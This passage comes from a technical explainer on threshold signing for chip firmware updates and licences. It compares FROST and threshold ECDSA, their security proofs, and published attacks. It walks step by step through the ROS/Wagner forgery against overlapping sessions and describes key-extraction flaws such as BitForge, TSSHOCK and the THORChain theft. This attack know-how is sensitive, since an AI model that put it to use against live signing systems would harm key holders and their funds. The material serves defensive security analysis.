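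Couriers are a pessimistic assumption. If each site has an online computer beside the offline machine, officials only have to carry messages across a room, and the delay depends mainly on how often they have to open the vault. FROST then needs two openings, or one if the holders sent their commitments earlier. With Ed25519-compatible signatures, any of the messages fits in a printed QR code, since a pair of commitments takes 64 bytes, a response takes 32, and the commitment list for three holders takes under 300. The update file is much larger, and each signing machine has to process all of it unless the group agrees to sign the file's hash instead.

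For a quarterly update, saving a day hardly justifies keeping secret nonces in storage for months. Advance commitments are easier to justify for an emergency fix, and a group could keep a small stock only for that purpose.

### What a valid signature guarantees

For a single signer, unforgeability means that an attacker cannot produce a signature on a message the signer never signed. A group needs a more careful definition, because some honest holders may have responded to a request while others refused. A request here means a message together with a list of chosen holders and their commitments. *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures* (Bellare, Crites and colleagues, 2022) sets out five levels of unforgeability, which differ in how much honest participation a valid signature implies.

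In a 3-of-5 group with one dishonest holder, the levels come to this:

| Level | What must have happened before a valid signature can exist |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least one honest holder responded to a request for this message |
| 1 | At least two honest holders did so |
| 2 | At least two honest holders responded to the same request |
| 3 | In addition, every honest holder on that request's list responded, except any whose listed commitments were fake |
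| 4 | In addition, every honest holder on the list responded, without exception |

Level 1 ensures that a 3-of-5 signature requires three states to take part. Under level 0, an early response from a single honest state might have been enough for a dishonest one to complete a signature. Levels 2 to 4 also have strong versions, which tie each signature to a particular request as well as to a message.

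Bellare and colleagues proved that FROST reaches the strong version of level 3. They also presented FROST2, which needs fewer computationally heavy operations because it uses one binding factor for the whole group instead of one per holder. FROST2 reaches only the strong version of level 2. Connolly and colleagues recommend against this shortcut because it removes the guarantee that the holders who started a session are the ones who produced its signature.

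FROST falls short of level 4, and this can matter even in an ordinary 3-of-5 group. Suppose holders 1 and 4 collude and control the coordinator. They send holder 5 a request that lists holders 2, 3 and 5, with made-up commitments for 2 and 3. Holder 5 finds its own commitments in the list and responds. Its Lagrange weight happens to be 1 both with holders 2 and 3 and with holders 1 and 4. Holders 1 and 4 know the nonces behind the fake commitments, so they can use their own shares with holder 5's response to complete the signature. Three holders have taken part, as required, but the session record names holders 2 and 3, two states that never saw the request.

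This would not let an attacker install an update with too few approvals, but it could cause a serious dispute about who approved it. As a simple remedy, Bellare and colleagues suggest that each holder sign its commitments with its own ordinary key. Holder 5 would then notice that the commitments for holders 2 and 3 were fake. The extra work is negligible for a handful of states.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

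The proofs of all these results treat the hash function as if it chose every output at random. They also rely on the one-more discrete logarithm assumption, which is stronger than the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. It says, for example, that an attacker who receives 101 random powers of g and may ask for the exponents of any 100 group elements still can't find all 101 exponents. The proofs require this stronger assumption because each response from an honest holder gives the attacker information similar to one of those 100 answers.

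The proofs for levels 2 and 3 also assume that a trusted party created the key, and states would want to avoid relying on one. Bellare and colleagues proved FROST2 secure with the key generation from the original FROST paper, but needed a further assumption about the proofs of possession. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the established results for FROST and FROST2 with distributed key generation reach level 0. Security at level 0 implies security at level 1, but with a weaker bound on the attacker's chance of success. For a 3-of-5 group the bound is ten times weaker, which is a small loss when an attack should take about 2^128 steps.

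### Attackers who choose their targets late

These proofs cover only static corruption, in which the attacker chooses at the start which holders to compromise. An intelligence agency could instead watch several signings before choosing whose machine to break into. Proving security against this adaptive corruption has been much harder.

*On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves, under the same assumptions as for static security, that FROST resists an adaptive attacker who compromises up to about half as many holders as the threshold would ideally allow. In a 3-of-5 group, this covers one compromised holder, but the aim is to withstand two. Its proof for the full number also assumes that the attacker produces new group elements only by combining those it has already seen (the algebraic group model), and that a new mathematical problem, low-dimensional vector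 representation, is hard. *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that nobody has seriously scrutinized this problem.

*On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026) describes an attack that would work if a related search problem turned out to be easy. The attacker builds R from the group's public key and the holders' public values, then searches for a set of holders whose shares would complete a forgery. It compromises only those holders and needs no response from any honest one. The attack would apply to a wide range of schemes whose signatures pass the ordinary Schnorr check. Nobody knows an easy way to solve the search problem, and Crites stresses that a missing proof does not mean a scheme is insecure.

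A small group of states has much less to worry about. An attacker facing a 3-of-5 group can choose among only ten pairs of holders, and the chance that a given pair completes a given forgery is about one in 2^256. Bellare and colleagues also point out that one can turn a static proof into an adaptive one by guessing which holders the attacker will choose. This weakens the bound by a factor of 2^n, which is 32 for five holders but would make the bound useless for a group of several hundred.

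Designers of larger systems now have other options. Bacho and colleagues' ms-FROST keeps the two rounds, reaches level 4 and withstands adaptive corruption of up to k − 1 holders without relying on the new problem. Its proof still uses the algebraic group model, however. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) presents FaFROST+, which also lets the group identify a holder that made a session fail. Crites reports that NIST strongly preferred proofs of adaptive security in its draft call for threshold schemes, so variants like these may matter to a group that wants an officially reviewed scheme.

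### FROST2+

In a recent preprint, Wang and colleagues at the digital-asset firm Solv Protocol propose a scheme called FROST2+ to keep FROST2's speed without its weaker guarantee. Each holder attaches to its commitments a short proof that it knows both nonces and its own share. The other holders refuse to respond if any proof fails. In the attack on holder 5, the colluding pair could not have produced proofs for holders 2 and 3 because they didn't have those holders' shares.

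Wang and colleagues claim the strong version of level 4 under the one-more discrete logarithm assumption, including with distributed key generation. They use the key generation protocol from the FROST paper, so the claim does not automatically extend to other key generation protocols. They consider only static corruption.

On a laptop, with groups from 35-of-50 to 140-of-200, FROST2+ produced 65 to 79 per cent more signatures per second than FROST when the preparatory work was done in advance. These timings leave out proof checking, which provides the extra security. With the preparation included, the advantage was 15 to 51 per cent.

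In the smallest group tested, the larger speedup cut the time to produce a signature from 0.49 to 0.30 milliseconds. That could matter for a service that issues licences all day, but not for governments that sign a few updates a year. Governments would gain more from the protection against false records, which they can already get in standard FROST by signing their commitments.

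## What goes wrong when signing sessions overlap?

FROST's second nonce and binding factor protect against an attacker who takes part in many sessions at once. In a simpler protocol without them, each chosen holder would send a single commitment, g^r. The coordinator would multiply the commitments to get R, everyone would compute c = H(R, PK, m), and each holder would respond with r + c·λ·s. Several published schemes work much like this, and some have security proofs for holders who run one session at a time. But when sessions overlap, an attacker can make the honest responses add up to a forgery.

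### An attacker who commits last

Suppose holders 1 and 3 sign together using the simpler protocol, and holder 3 is dishonest. Holder 3 waits for holder 1's commitment before choosing its own. Since R is the product of the two commitments, holder 3 can try many commitments and see which c each one produces. This doesn't help holder 3 in a single session, because every c it can produce is a hash of the message that holder 1 has approved.

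The danger comes from adding up responses. Holder 3 opens several sessions and collects holder 1's commitments in all of them before sending any of its own. If holder 1's nonces are r₁, r₂ and so on, and its share multiplied by its Lagrange weight is w, its responses will add up to

(r₁ + r₂ + …) + (c₁ + c₂ + …)·w.

The sum of holder 1's responses has the form of a single response. Holder 3 can multiply holder 1's commitments together to get R*, choose an update m* that holder 1 has never seen, and compute c* = H(R*, PK, m*). If holder 3 can make the challenges c₁, c₂, … add up to c*, the sum of the responses is holder 1's part of a signature on m*. Holder 3 then adds its own part to complete the forgery.

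Holder 3 cannot set the hashes directly, but it can list many possible values for each session by trying different commitments, and it needs only one value from each list. Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues describe an attack in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2019) in which every session uses the same message, so holder 1 needs to have approved only one update. Holder 3 knows its own nonces, so it can finish every session properly, and holder 1 sees only a series of successful signatures on that update.

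### The ROS problem

Claus Schnorr studied a general form of this puzzle in 2001. He was working on blind signatures, in which the signer cannot see the message. The name ROS stands for "random inhomogeneities in an overdetermined, solvable system of linear equations". The attacker looks for numbers c₁ to c_ℓ that satisfy ℓ + 1 different equations, each of the form

a₁·c₁ + a₂·c₂ + … + a_ℓ·c_ℓ + a₀ = H(a₀, a₁, …, a_ℓ, x).

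For each equation, the attacker picks the coefficients and a label x, and the hash then fixes the right-hand side, which is the random inhomogeneity. The system is overdetermined because it has one more equation than unknowns. Numbers that satisfy the first ℓ equations would normally satisfy the last one with probability only 1/q, so the attacker has to choose equations that share a solution.

In the signing attack, the unknowns are the hashes in the open sessions. Each session supplies one equation, which sets c_j equal to the real hash for that session. The extra equation, a₁·c₁ + a₂·c₂ + … = c*, comes from the forgery. Holder 3 raises each of holder 1's commitments to the matching coefficient and multiplies the results to get R*. In the simple sum above, all the coefficients were 1.

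In 2020, Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues showed in *On the (in)security of ROS* how to choose the coefficients so that the equations always hold. Their method requires about as many open sessions as q has bits.

1. For each session, holder 3 finds two commitments of its own that lead to two different hashes.
2. It chooses the coefficients so that switching from the first hash to the second adds 1 to the total in session 1, 2 in session 2, 4 in session 3, and so on. Each coefficient is the desired step divided by the difference between the two hashes.
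3. It computes R* from the coefficients and holder 1's commitments, and then c*.
4. It works out the total for the first hash in every session and subtracts this from c*. It writes the result in binary and switches the sessions where the binary digit is 1.
5. It sends the chosen commitments, collects the responses, multiplies them by the coefficients and adds them up.

The toy key from the earlier examples has q = 11. Four sessions are enough because four binary digits can express any number up to 15. Holder 1's share times its weight is 7, and its secret nonces in the four sessions are 3, 6, 2 and 8. The hashes are again made up.

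| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1's commitment | 8 | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Two possible hashes | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 1 or 3 | 8 or 10 |
| Coefficient | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Effect of switching | +1 | +2 | +4 | +8 |
| Hash used | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Holder 1's response | 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Holder 3 computes R* as 8·18²·4²·3⁴, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Suppose the hash of 13, the public key and the forged update is 8. With the first hash in every session, the total would be 3 + 10 + 2 + 32 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Holder 3 needs 5 more to reach 8. Switching to the second hash adds 1 in session 1 and 4 in session 3, so it switches both.

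The responses, multiplied by their coefficients, add up to 9 + 16 + 2 + 36 = 63, which reduces to 8. Holder 3's own part is 8·5·7 = 280, which reduces to 5, so z = 8 + 5 = 13, which reduces to 2. A chip that receives the signature (13, 2) computes 2² = 4 on one side and 13·6⁸, which also reduces to 4, on the other, so it accepts an update that holder 1 never saw.

### From Schnorr's problem to practical attacks

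Schnorr had shown that anyone who could solve the ROS problem could obtain one more blind signature than the signer had issued. According to NIST's announcement of a talk on the later attack (2022), he already debated how hard the problem was.

Two lists of about √q random numbers probably contain a pair, one from each list, that adds up to a given target. Finding that pair takes about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit q. In 2002, David Wagner found that the search is much faster with more lists. His algorithm merges the lists in pairs and keeps only sums close to the target, then merges the resulting lists in the same way until a sum equals the target. With four lists, this takes about 2^85 steps. Nobody seems to have formally analysed the algorithm for numbers modulo a prime, but cryptographers treat it as a standard tool.

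From 2008 to 2018, researchers proposed four families of two-round multisignatures (BCJ, MWLD, CoSi and the first version of MuSig), in which each signer has its own key pair and all must sign. Drijvers and colleagues later showed that Wagner's algorithm breaks all four. For a 256-bit group, they report that a forgery takes 2^62 steps with 15 open sessions, which they consider feasible on a modern computing cluster, and fewer than 2^45 steps with 127. In *MuSig2*, Nick, Ruffing and Seurin estimate about 2^39 operations for 128 sessions. This matters for updates because other researchers had already built a decentralized software-update system on CoSi.

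All of these schemes except CoSi had published security proofs. Such a proof assumes that a forger exists and uses the forger to compute a discrete logarithm. It runs the forger, rewinds it to an earlier point, runs it again with different hash outputs, and compares the two forgeries. If a signing session is open at the rewind point, the forger may present a different hash the second time. The proof would then need two valid responses for the same nonce, which only someone who already knew the key could supply. Drijvers and colleagues found this gap and showed that no proof of the usual kinds can close it if the one-more discrete logarithm problem is hard.

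Experts kept missing the gap, even though, according to Nick and colleagues, Nicolosi and others had described it about 15 years earlier and avoided it by restricting overlapping sessions. Drijvers and colleagues' own first proposal to replace CoSi had a faulty proof, which an anonymous referee caught.

Benhamouda and colleagues then extended the attack to threshold signatures, including the threshold Schnorr scheme of Gennaro and colleagues, which uses Pedersen's protocol to create each nonce. That scheme's security proof is still valid because it covers only sessions that run one after another. Using the unbiased key generation protocol for the nonces also stops the attack. The January 2020 version of FROST was vulnerable too, and Komlo and Goldberg changed it that July. In 2024, Benhamouda and colleagues clarified that their attacks do not extend to two anonymous-credential and blind-signature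 schemes they had originally listed as affected.

An attacker with fewer sessions than q has bits can combine the binary method with Wagner's algorithm. The table gives the work and memory this takes for a 256-bit group. The memory figures and the work for nine sessions are rough calculations from Benhamouda and colleagues' formula, assuming 32 bytes per stored number.

| Open sessions | Work | Memory |
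|---|---|---|
| 9 | About 2^67 steps | Over a billion terabytes |
| 16 | About 2^55 steps | About 290,000 terabytes |
| 128 | About 2^32 steps | About 15 gigabytes |
| 197 | About 2^20 steps | About 5 megabytes |
| 256 | Seconds on an ordinary computer | Negligible |

Nine sessions are therefore enough in theory, but the attacker would need an enormous amount of storage unless it found a way to use less memory by computing for longer. With 128 sessions, the attacker could run the attack on a laptop.

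In *Dimensional eROSion*, Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) further reduced the number of sessions needed for the fast attack, from log₂ q to about 0.725 log₂ q. They forged a blind Schnorr signature in a 256-bit group within seconds, using 192 open sessions. The improvement comes from writing numbers in base three or higher, where each digit carries more information than a binary digit.

### Where the attack fails against FROST

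In the four-session example, holder 3 first computed R* and c*, and only then decided which of the two hashes to use in each session. FROST makes it impossible to do these steps in that order.

In FROST, each holder contributes d + ρ·e to the nonce, where the binding factor ρ is a hash of the message and everyone's commitments. If holder 3 changes its commitment to get a different c, ρ changes too, and so does holder 1's contribution. That changes R*, so c* is no longer the number holder 3 was aiming for.

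Suppose holder 1's nonces in session 3 are d = 4 and e = 1. If holder 3's first commitment leads to ρ = 9, holder 1 contributes 4 + 9 = 13, which is 2 mod 11, the same as before. If the second commitment leads to ρ = 3, holder 1 contributes 4 + 3 = 7. The coefficient for session 3 is 2, so switching to the second commitment raises the exponent of R* by 2 × (7 − 2) = 10, from 7 to 17, which is 6 mod 11. R* is now 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 mod 23, and the hash of 18 is unrelated to the hash of 13. Each combination of choices therefore has its own target. Holder 3 can still test combinations one by one, but at real sizes each has about a one in 2^256 chance of working.

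The binding factor ρ has to cover the message because holders may exchange commitments in advance. If ρ depended only on the commitments, holder 3 could keep them fixed and vary the messages. R* would stay the same while holder 3 still had two hashes to choose from in each session, and the attack would work again.

Nick and colleagues explain that a binding factor would also be insufficient with only one nonce. Holder 1's response would be ρ·r + c·w. Holder 3 could divide it by ρ to get r + (c/ρ)·w, then run the earlier attack with c/ρ in place of c. With two nonces, dividing by ρ leaves d/ρ + e, which still depends on ρ and so changes with every choice.

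Three teams arrived at this idea at about the same time, for FROST and the multisignature schemes MuSig2 and DWMS. Komlo and Goldberg's original proof for FROST applied only to a variant with an extra round. The later proofs by Bellare and colleagues, described above, cover the two-round protocol with overlapping sessions.

### Two other repairs

A third round of messages also stops the attack. Each holder first sends a hash of its nonce commitment, and reveals the commitment only after receiving everyone's hashes. Holder 3 must therefore choose its commitment before seeing holder 1's, so it can't steer c. Mihir Bellare and Gregory Neven introduced this step for multisignatures in 2006, and MuSig's designers adopted it after the attack on their two-round version. Wang and colleagues mention several later threshold schemes with three rounds.

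Alternatively, holders can keep two rounds and finish or abandon each session before starting the next. Drijvers and colleagues proved CoSi secure under this rule, assuming that every signer knows the private key behind its public key. Their proof also allows a few overlapping sessions, but the number can grow only with the logarithm of the security level. Each honest holder has to enforce the rule itself, because the coordinator may be dishonest. A government that keeps the same share on two machines would need to ensure that only one of them has a session open at a time.

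The delays below use the same courier assumptions as before, with a day for each one-way trip.

| Repair | Can sessions overlap? | Waiting time | With the first messages sent in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nonces and a binding factor | Yes | 3 days | 2 days |
| A third round | Yes | 5 days | 4 days |
| One session at a time | No | 3 days | 2 days, with one commitment sent in advance |

In the three-round protocol, holders can send only the hashes in advance, which saves one trip out of five. If they revealed the commitments before the message was fixed, an attacker could steer c by varying the message.

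Other remedies suit chips poorly. Benhamouda and colleagues suggest much larger groups, strict limits on the signing rate and frequent key changes. A larger group would require a different verifier in the chip, and a root key stored in fuses is hard to change. mBCJ, the repaired two-round scheme of Drijvers and colleagues, produces signatures that are more than twice the size of a Schnorr signature and that an ordinary Schnorr verifier can't check. All three repairs in the table produce ordinary Schnorr signatures.

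### Open sessions in updates and licences

States that sign four updates a year would need four years to reach 16 sessions, and each session would normally end before the next began, leaving the attacker nothing to combine. A bigger concern is that a dishonest coordinator could keep claiming that messages had been lost and ask for a new session on the same update. If holder 1 left the old sessions open, the coordinator could collect as many commitments as it liked and answer them all at once. The signing machine should therefore delete an abandoned session's nonces before starting another session.

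Sending commitments in advance has an effect similar to overlapping sessions. In a scheme with one nonce, every unused commitment an attacker has seen counts as an open session, even if there is no update to sign yet. Only FROST's binding factor makes a stock of twelve commitments safe to publish.

Licences give an attacker far more opportunities. With a million chips and about 1.7 licences a second, a dishonest holder could get 192 sessions open at once by delaying its replies for less than two minutes. At 23,000 licences a second, a delay of less than a hundredth of a second would be enough.

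Running signing sessions one at a time would severely limit the service. If a session takes 0.4 seconds, which is plausible for two exchanges between distant capitals, each holder could sign only 2.5 licences a second. That is barely enough for one licence per chip per week, and far too few to license every security block twice a day. At that higher volume, about 9,200 sessions would be open at any moment, even if everyone were honest.

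If a vulnerable licensing service used the same key as firmware updates, an attacker could use a few hundred licence-signing sessions to forge an update, because the forged message can be anything. Petrie's 2024 design uses separate keys for licences and firmware. A group of states should do the same even with FROST, in case the binding factor is implemented incorrectly.

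## Why is threshold ECDSA harder, and how has it failed?

FROST works because a Schnorr signature is a sum, and each holder can compute one part of it. Many devices instead check signatures made with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a long-standing American standard that Bitcoin also uses. ECDSA needs the same kind of group and key pair as Schnorr, but its signing equation multiplies secrets together. Holders need more elaborate protocols to do this multiplication jointly, and errors in those protocols have repeatedly let a single dishonest holder recover the whole private key.

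### The signing equation

The standard formula is

s = k⁻¹(e + r·d).

The letters have new meanings here. d is the private key, k is the nonce, and e is the hash of the message. The signer computes g^k and converts it into a public number, r. The signature is the pair (r, s). k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k.

The toy key from the earlier examples is d = 9. With k = 3 and e = 4, g^k is 2^3 = 8, so r = 8. The bracket is 4 + 8·9 = 76, which is 10 on the 11-hour clock. The inverse k⁻¹ is 4, because 3·4 = 12, which is 1 on the clock. So s = 4·10 = 40, which is 7 on the clock.

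Suppose holders 1 and 3 sign together. Their weighted key shares are 7 and 2, and they choose nonce parts 1 and 2. They can't invert the nonce by inverting each part and adding the results, because 1⁻¹ + 2⁻¹ = 1 + 6 = 7, while the inverse of the full nonce, 3, is 4. Even if they had pieces of k⁻¹, multiplying it by d would require multiplying one holder's secrets by the other's.

Holders can avoid inverting a secret by picking additional random numbers that add up to a mask, φ. In the version that HashCloak's *(t, n) case from Doerner et al. (2023)* explains, they jointly compute u = k·φ and v = φ·d. The signature is then

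s = (e·φ + r·v)/u,

because φ cancels. The holders can publish u, since the random mask hides k, and anyone can divide by a public number. If holders 1 and 3 pick 4 and 1, φ is 5, u is 15 (or 4 on the clock), and v is 45 (or 1). The result is (4·5 + 8·1)/4 = 7, as before.

The signers still have to do the multiplications. One term of k·φ is holder 3's 2 multiplied by holder 1's 4. The two holders need to convert this product into two numbers that add up to 8, one for each holder, without revealing the 2 or the 4. Every pair of signers has to do four of these conversions per signature, so three signers need 12. The main protocols differ in how they do the conversions.

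### Multiplying encrypted numbers

Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder published the GG18 and GG20 protocols in 2018 and 2020. Both use Paillier encryption, which lets someone add to an encrypted number, or multiply it by a known number, without decrypting it.

1. Holder 3 encrypts its 2 with its own Paillier key and sends the result to holder 1.
2. Holder 1 multiplies the encrypted number by 4, adds a random mask of 30 and sends it back.
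3. Holder 3 decrypts 2·4 + 30 = 38, which is 5 on the clock. Holder 1 keeps −30, which is 3.

The two results add up to 8, as required. But Paillier arithmetic wraps around at N, a number much larger than q and typically 2,048 bits long. N should be the product of two large secret primes. A holder that deliberately builds N from other factors, or encrypts a number far larger than the protocol allows, may learn something about the other holder's secret from what it decrypts.

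Each holder must therefore prove that its N has the right form. It also attaches range proofs to its messages to show that a hidden number is within the permitted limits without revealing the number. HashCloak's *(t, n) case from Canetti et al. (2021)* notes that CGGMP21, the successor to GG20, also relies heavily on Paillier encryption and such proofs.

### Multiplying by oblivious transfer

In an oblivious transfer, a sender offers two values and the recipient takes one. The sender doesn't learn which value the recipient took, and the recipient learns nothing about the other value. The DKLs protocols, named after Doerner, Kondi, Lee and shelat, use oblivious transfer to multiply.

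Holder 3 writes its 2 in binary, as 10. For the ones digit, holder 1 offers a choice between 6, a random number, and 6 + 4. For the twos digit, it offers a choice between 2, another random number, and 2 + 8. Holder 3 takes the first value where its digit is 0 and the second where it is 1, so it receives 6 for the ones digit and 2 + 8 = 10 for the twos digit. These add up to 16, which is 5 on the clock. Holder 1 keeps −(6 + 2), which is 3 on the clock.

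All of this arithmetic is modulo q, so the holders need neither Paillier keys nor range proofs. They do need checks that catch a sender who offers inconsistent values, and they exchange more data. Offering two 32-byte values for each binary digit of a 256-bit number would take 16 kilobytes per multiplication. The two encrypted numbers in the Paillier version take about one kilobyte, not counting any proofs.

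### Rounds, assumptions and blame

The first practical protocols that allowed any threshold took eight rounds to sign. The table gives the figures for later protocols. The waiting times are based on couriers taking a day each way, as before, so each additional round adds two days.

| Protocol | How holders multiply secrets | Rounds | Waiting time | Can identify a cheater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROST (Schnorr) | Not needed | 2 | 3 days | Yes, with an honest coordinator |
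| GG20 | Paillier | 7 | 13 days | Yes |
| CGGMP21 | Paillier | 4 | 7 days | Yes |
| DKLs23 | Oblivious transfer | 3 | 5 days | Not in the standard version |

The "one round" in the title of *One Round Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Abort* (Gennaro and Goldfeder, 2020) is the final round, the one that needs the message. *UC Non-Interactive, Proactive, Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Aborts* (Canetti, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement for CGGMP21, in which holders can complete the first three rounds in advance and store the result, called a presignature. Signing an update then takes two days by courier, the same as FROST with stored commitments.

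Paillier encryption is secure only if nobody else can factor N, an assumption that ordinary ECDSA doesn't need. DKLs23, a protocol by Doerner, Kondi and colleagues (2023), avoids this assumption. They prove the protocol secure even when most signers are dishonest, given a secure way to commit to values and to multiply two parties' secrets.

Newer protocols need less communication. In *Three-Round (Robust) Threshold ECDSA from Threshold CL Encryption*, Jiang, Tang and Xue (2026) point out that the amount of data each DKLs23 signer sends grows with the number of signers, and they aim to keep it constant without adding a round. The protocol in *Threshold ECDSA in Two Rounds* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs no more rounds than FROST, and its reported message size is 1.9 kilobytes. All these data volumes are negligible for a handful of states signing four updates a year, and the number of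 proofs and checks their software has to get right matters much more.

### Checks that developers left out

*Alpha-Rays* (Tymokhanov and Shlomovits, 2021) showed how to extract keys from implementations of GG18 and GG20. A developer's reply to lastmjs in *Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* explained that, in one case, an optimization had replaced the range proofs with checks that required less computation, which leaked the secret bit by bit. In another case, the software accepted a key that was too small, and one dishonest party could recover the full signing key after a single valid signature. Ledger's *Alpha-Rays* (2021) advised users of vulnerable implementations to create new wallets, because a software fix doesn't help if someone has already extracted the key. If a chip's root key is stored in fuses, it may be impossible to replace.

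In 2023 the custody-technology firm Fireblocks disclosed a set of flaws called BitForge. Implementations of GG18 and GG20 had not checked that other holders' Paillier keys were well formed, so a dishonest signer could extract the signing key. Blockworks reported that this took 16 signatures in some implementations and up to a billion in others.

BitForge also covered Lindell17, a two-party protocol that requires the parties to stop using a key once a signature fails. Some wallets instead treated the failure as a routine error and retried. According to mpcsec, a catalogue of implementation mistakes, each attempt revealed one bit of a secret, and a few hundred attempts revealed the key. Fireblocks' *Lindell17 Abort Vulnerability Technical Report* names ZenGo and Coinbase among those affected. Both fixed the problem and said nobody had exploited it.

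Fireblocks had found a more basic flaw at the custody firm BitGo, whose software skipped a required proof. FF News' *Fireblocks Researchers Uncover BitGo Wallet Vulnerability* reported that an attacker could extract a full key in under a minute. BitGo suspended the service five days after Fireblocks notified it.

*New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presented TSSHOCK, which involved ambiguous encoding. Many of the proofs hash a list of numbers to produce an unpredictable challenge. If software joins the numbers together without marking where each one ends, the lists "1, 23" and "12, 3" both become "123", so a dishonest prover can pass off one list as another. Verichains, the security firm where most of the team worked, built working attacks on Binance's tss-lib and on versions used by Multichain, THORChain, Threshold Network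 and Swingby. Taurus's implementation of the newer CGGMP21 was also vulnerable. Verichains estimated that at least $8 billion was at risk.

Some developers had also weakened proofs to make them faster. In one proof, a cheater has a 1-in-2 chance of passing each repetition, so tss-lib repeats it 128 times. Multichain ran it only once, according to the mpcsec catalogue. The catalogue also describes a flaw in ING's threshold ECDSA library, whose routine for replacing shares depended on a broadcast channel the application might not have.

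Implementations that use oblivious transfer avoid the Paillier errors but have had others. Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) disclosed that a dishonest participant in one implementation could recover the signing key by watching which sessions failed. A consistency check passed or failed depending on another party's secret bits, and the software reused the same initial transfers, so the attacker could keep collecting bits. *Devious Transfer*, by Frenkel, Kogan and Riva, reports three critical flaws, two of which exposed signing keys, in open-source oblivious transfer libraries.

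### The THORChain theft

For years, these flaws were mostly research findings. On 15 May 2026, someone used flaws of this kind to steal about $10.7 million from THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies between blockchains. THORChain keeps its funds in five vaults, each with a GG20 key shared among the nodes assigned to it. In a vault with 18 nodes, 12 must sign, but the thief needed only one node, which had joined two days before the theft.

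THORChain's investigation found three weaknesses in its old copy of tss-lib. The software did not properly check Paillier keys, a range proof failed to bind a holder to the number it had encrypted, and a random value meant to hide information in another proof was too small to do so. The thief's node made signing sessions fail 864 times, and each failure revealed a little more about the other nodes' shares. The failures looked like ordinary network trouble. Once the thief had the whole key, they could produce signatures indistinguishable from legitimate ones. Automatic monitoring noticed the missing money only after it had left the vault.

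Binance had already fixed two of the weaknesses in 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain knew about BitForge and TSSHOCK, and in late 2025 it checked its software and concluded that neither attack applied. It judged each weakness minor on its own, and nobody had published the combination of all three. THORChain later wrote that fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack.

THORChain had been planning to replace GG20 with a DKLs protocol, but it wanted a way to identify nodes that disrupted signing, which standard DKLs software did not offer. It had hired a company in November 2025 to add this feature and was still waiting for it when the theft took place.

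A low signing rate protects against only the slower attacks. States would probably notice 864 failures in a process that should run four times a year. But in Apache Milagro's signing library, the most severe BitForge case that mpcsec lists, a single session could expose a holder's share, and Verichains claimed to extract whole keys in one or two sessions. After an unexplained failure, a holder's machine should stop and not try again until someone has investigated.

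### Were these only coding errors?

Defenders of threshold ECDSA can say that most of these cases involved careless implementations of old protocols, and that fixes exist. Peterson (2026) takes a similar view in *One bad node*. He reports that the cryptographer Arik Galansky wants developers to retire GG18, GG20, Lindell17, the early DKLs protocols and several unmaintained libraries. He considers CGGMP21 safe from the kind of attack that hit THORChain, and sees almost no exposure when vetted members run the protocol.

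But CGGMP21 itself had a serious flaw, this one in the published paper. Varlakov's *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* reports that the 2021 version omitted a check on Paillier keys from its instructions, although its security proof assumed that holders performed it. Developers at the wallet company Dfns followed the instructions and left the check out. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66016* (2025), an official vulnerability notice, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 because one malicious signer could reconstruct the full private key. The paper's last revision, from October 2024, includes the check, but the notice appeared only in November 2025.

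CGGMP21 also has a problem with presignatures. If holders use one to sign a hash without seeing the original message, an attacker can turn the result into a signature on a message they never approved. Varlakov explains that this can't be fixed within the protocol, so the developers changed their library. According to GitLab's advisory, the new version accepts a hash only if the software has received the original message.

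This forgery matters if holders carry only an update's hash to their offline machines. With ECDSA presignatures, each machine should compute the hash itself from the full file. If the holders run all the rounds after receiving the message, signing a bare hash does not allow the forgery.

Auditors keep finding serious flaws in newer code as well. Trail of Bits' audit *NEAR One Robust ECDSA* (February 2026) lists ten issues. Two were high-severity attacks, one of them new, that could extract the key by giving different signers different views of a session.

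Schnorr implementations also have bugs. mpcsec describes software based on FROST that failed to check the length of a holder's list of commitments, so a dishonest holder could secretly raise the number of signers required. But Schnorr signing doesn't need the Paillier keys, range proofs or oblivious transfers that caused most of the failures above. THORChain's vault keys for Solana, which use a Schnorr-type signature, were not exposed to the theft.

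Vetting members would also protect states less than it protects companies. Each state would know who the other holders were, but would have to assume that the other states' intelligence agencies might attack the protocol. THORChain says that two advanced cryptographers, working around the clock with AI models, needed considerable effort to reproduce the theft, and a major state has many more specialists than that.

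### Designs submitted to NIST

Brandão and Peralta's call for threshold schemes has a subcategory for ECDSA, and at least seven teams had given NIST previews of such schemes by November 2026. The DKLs team combines oblivious transfer with VOLE, a related technique that produces many secret products at once. Another team's scheme, Octopus, uses class-group encryption. Like Paillier, this allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it can work modulo q directly, as ECDSA does. This removes the mismatch that made range proofs necessary with Paillier.

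Trout++, Twig and KU are also candidates. Dfns made KU its default after one of its cryptographers identified the presignature problem in CGGMP21 in May 2025. Varlakov says more than 99 per cent of Dfns customers now use KU. The KU and Twig teams have told NIST that patents may apply to their schemes. Two other candidates, TECLA and Stoats, work only for two parties, so they would not suit a larger group of states.

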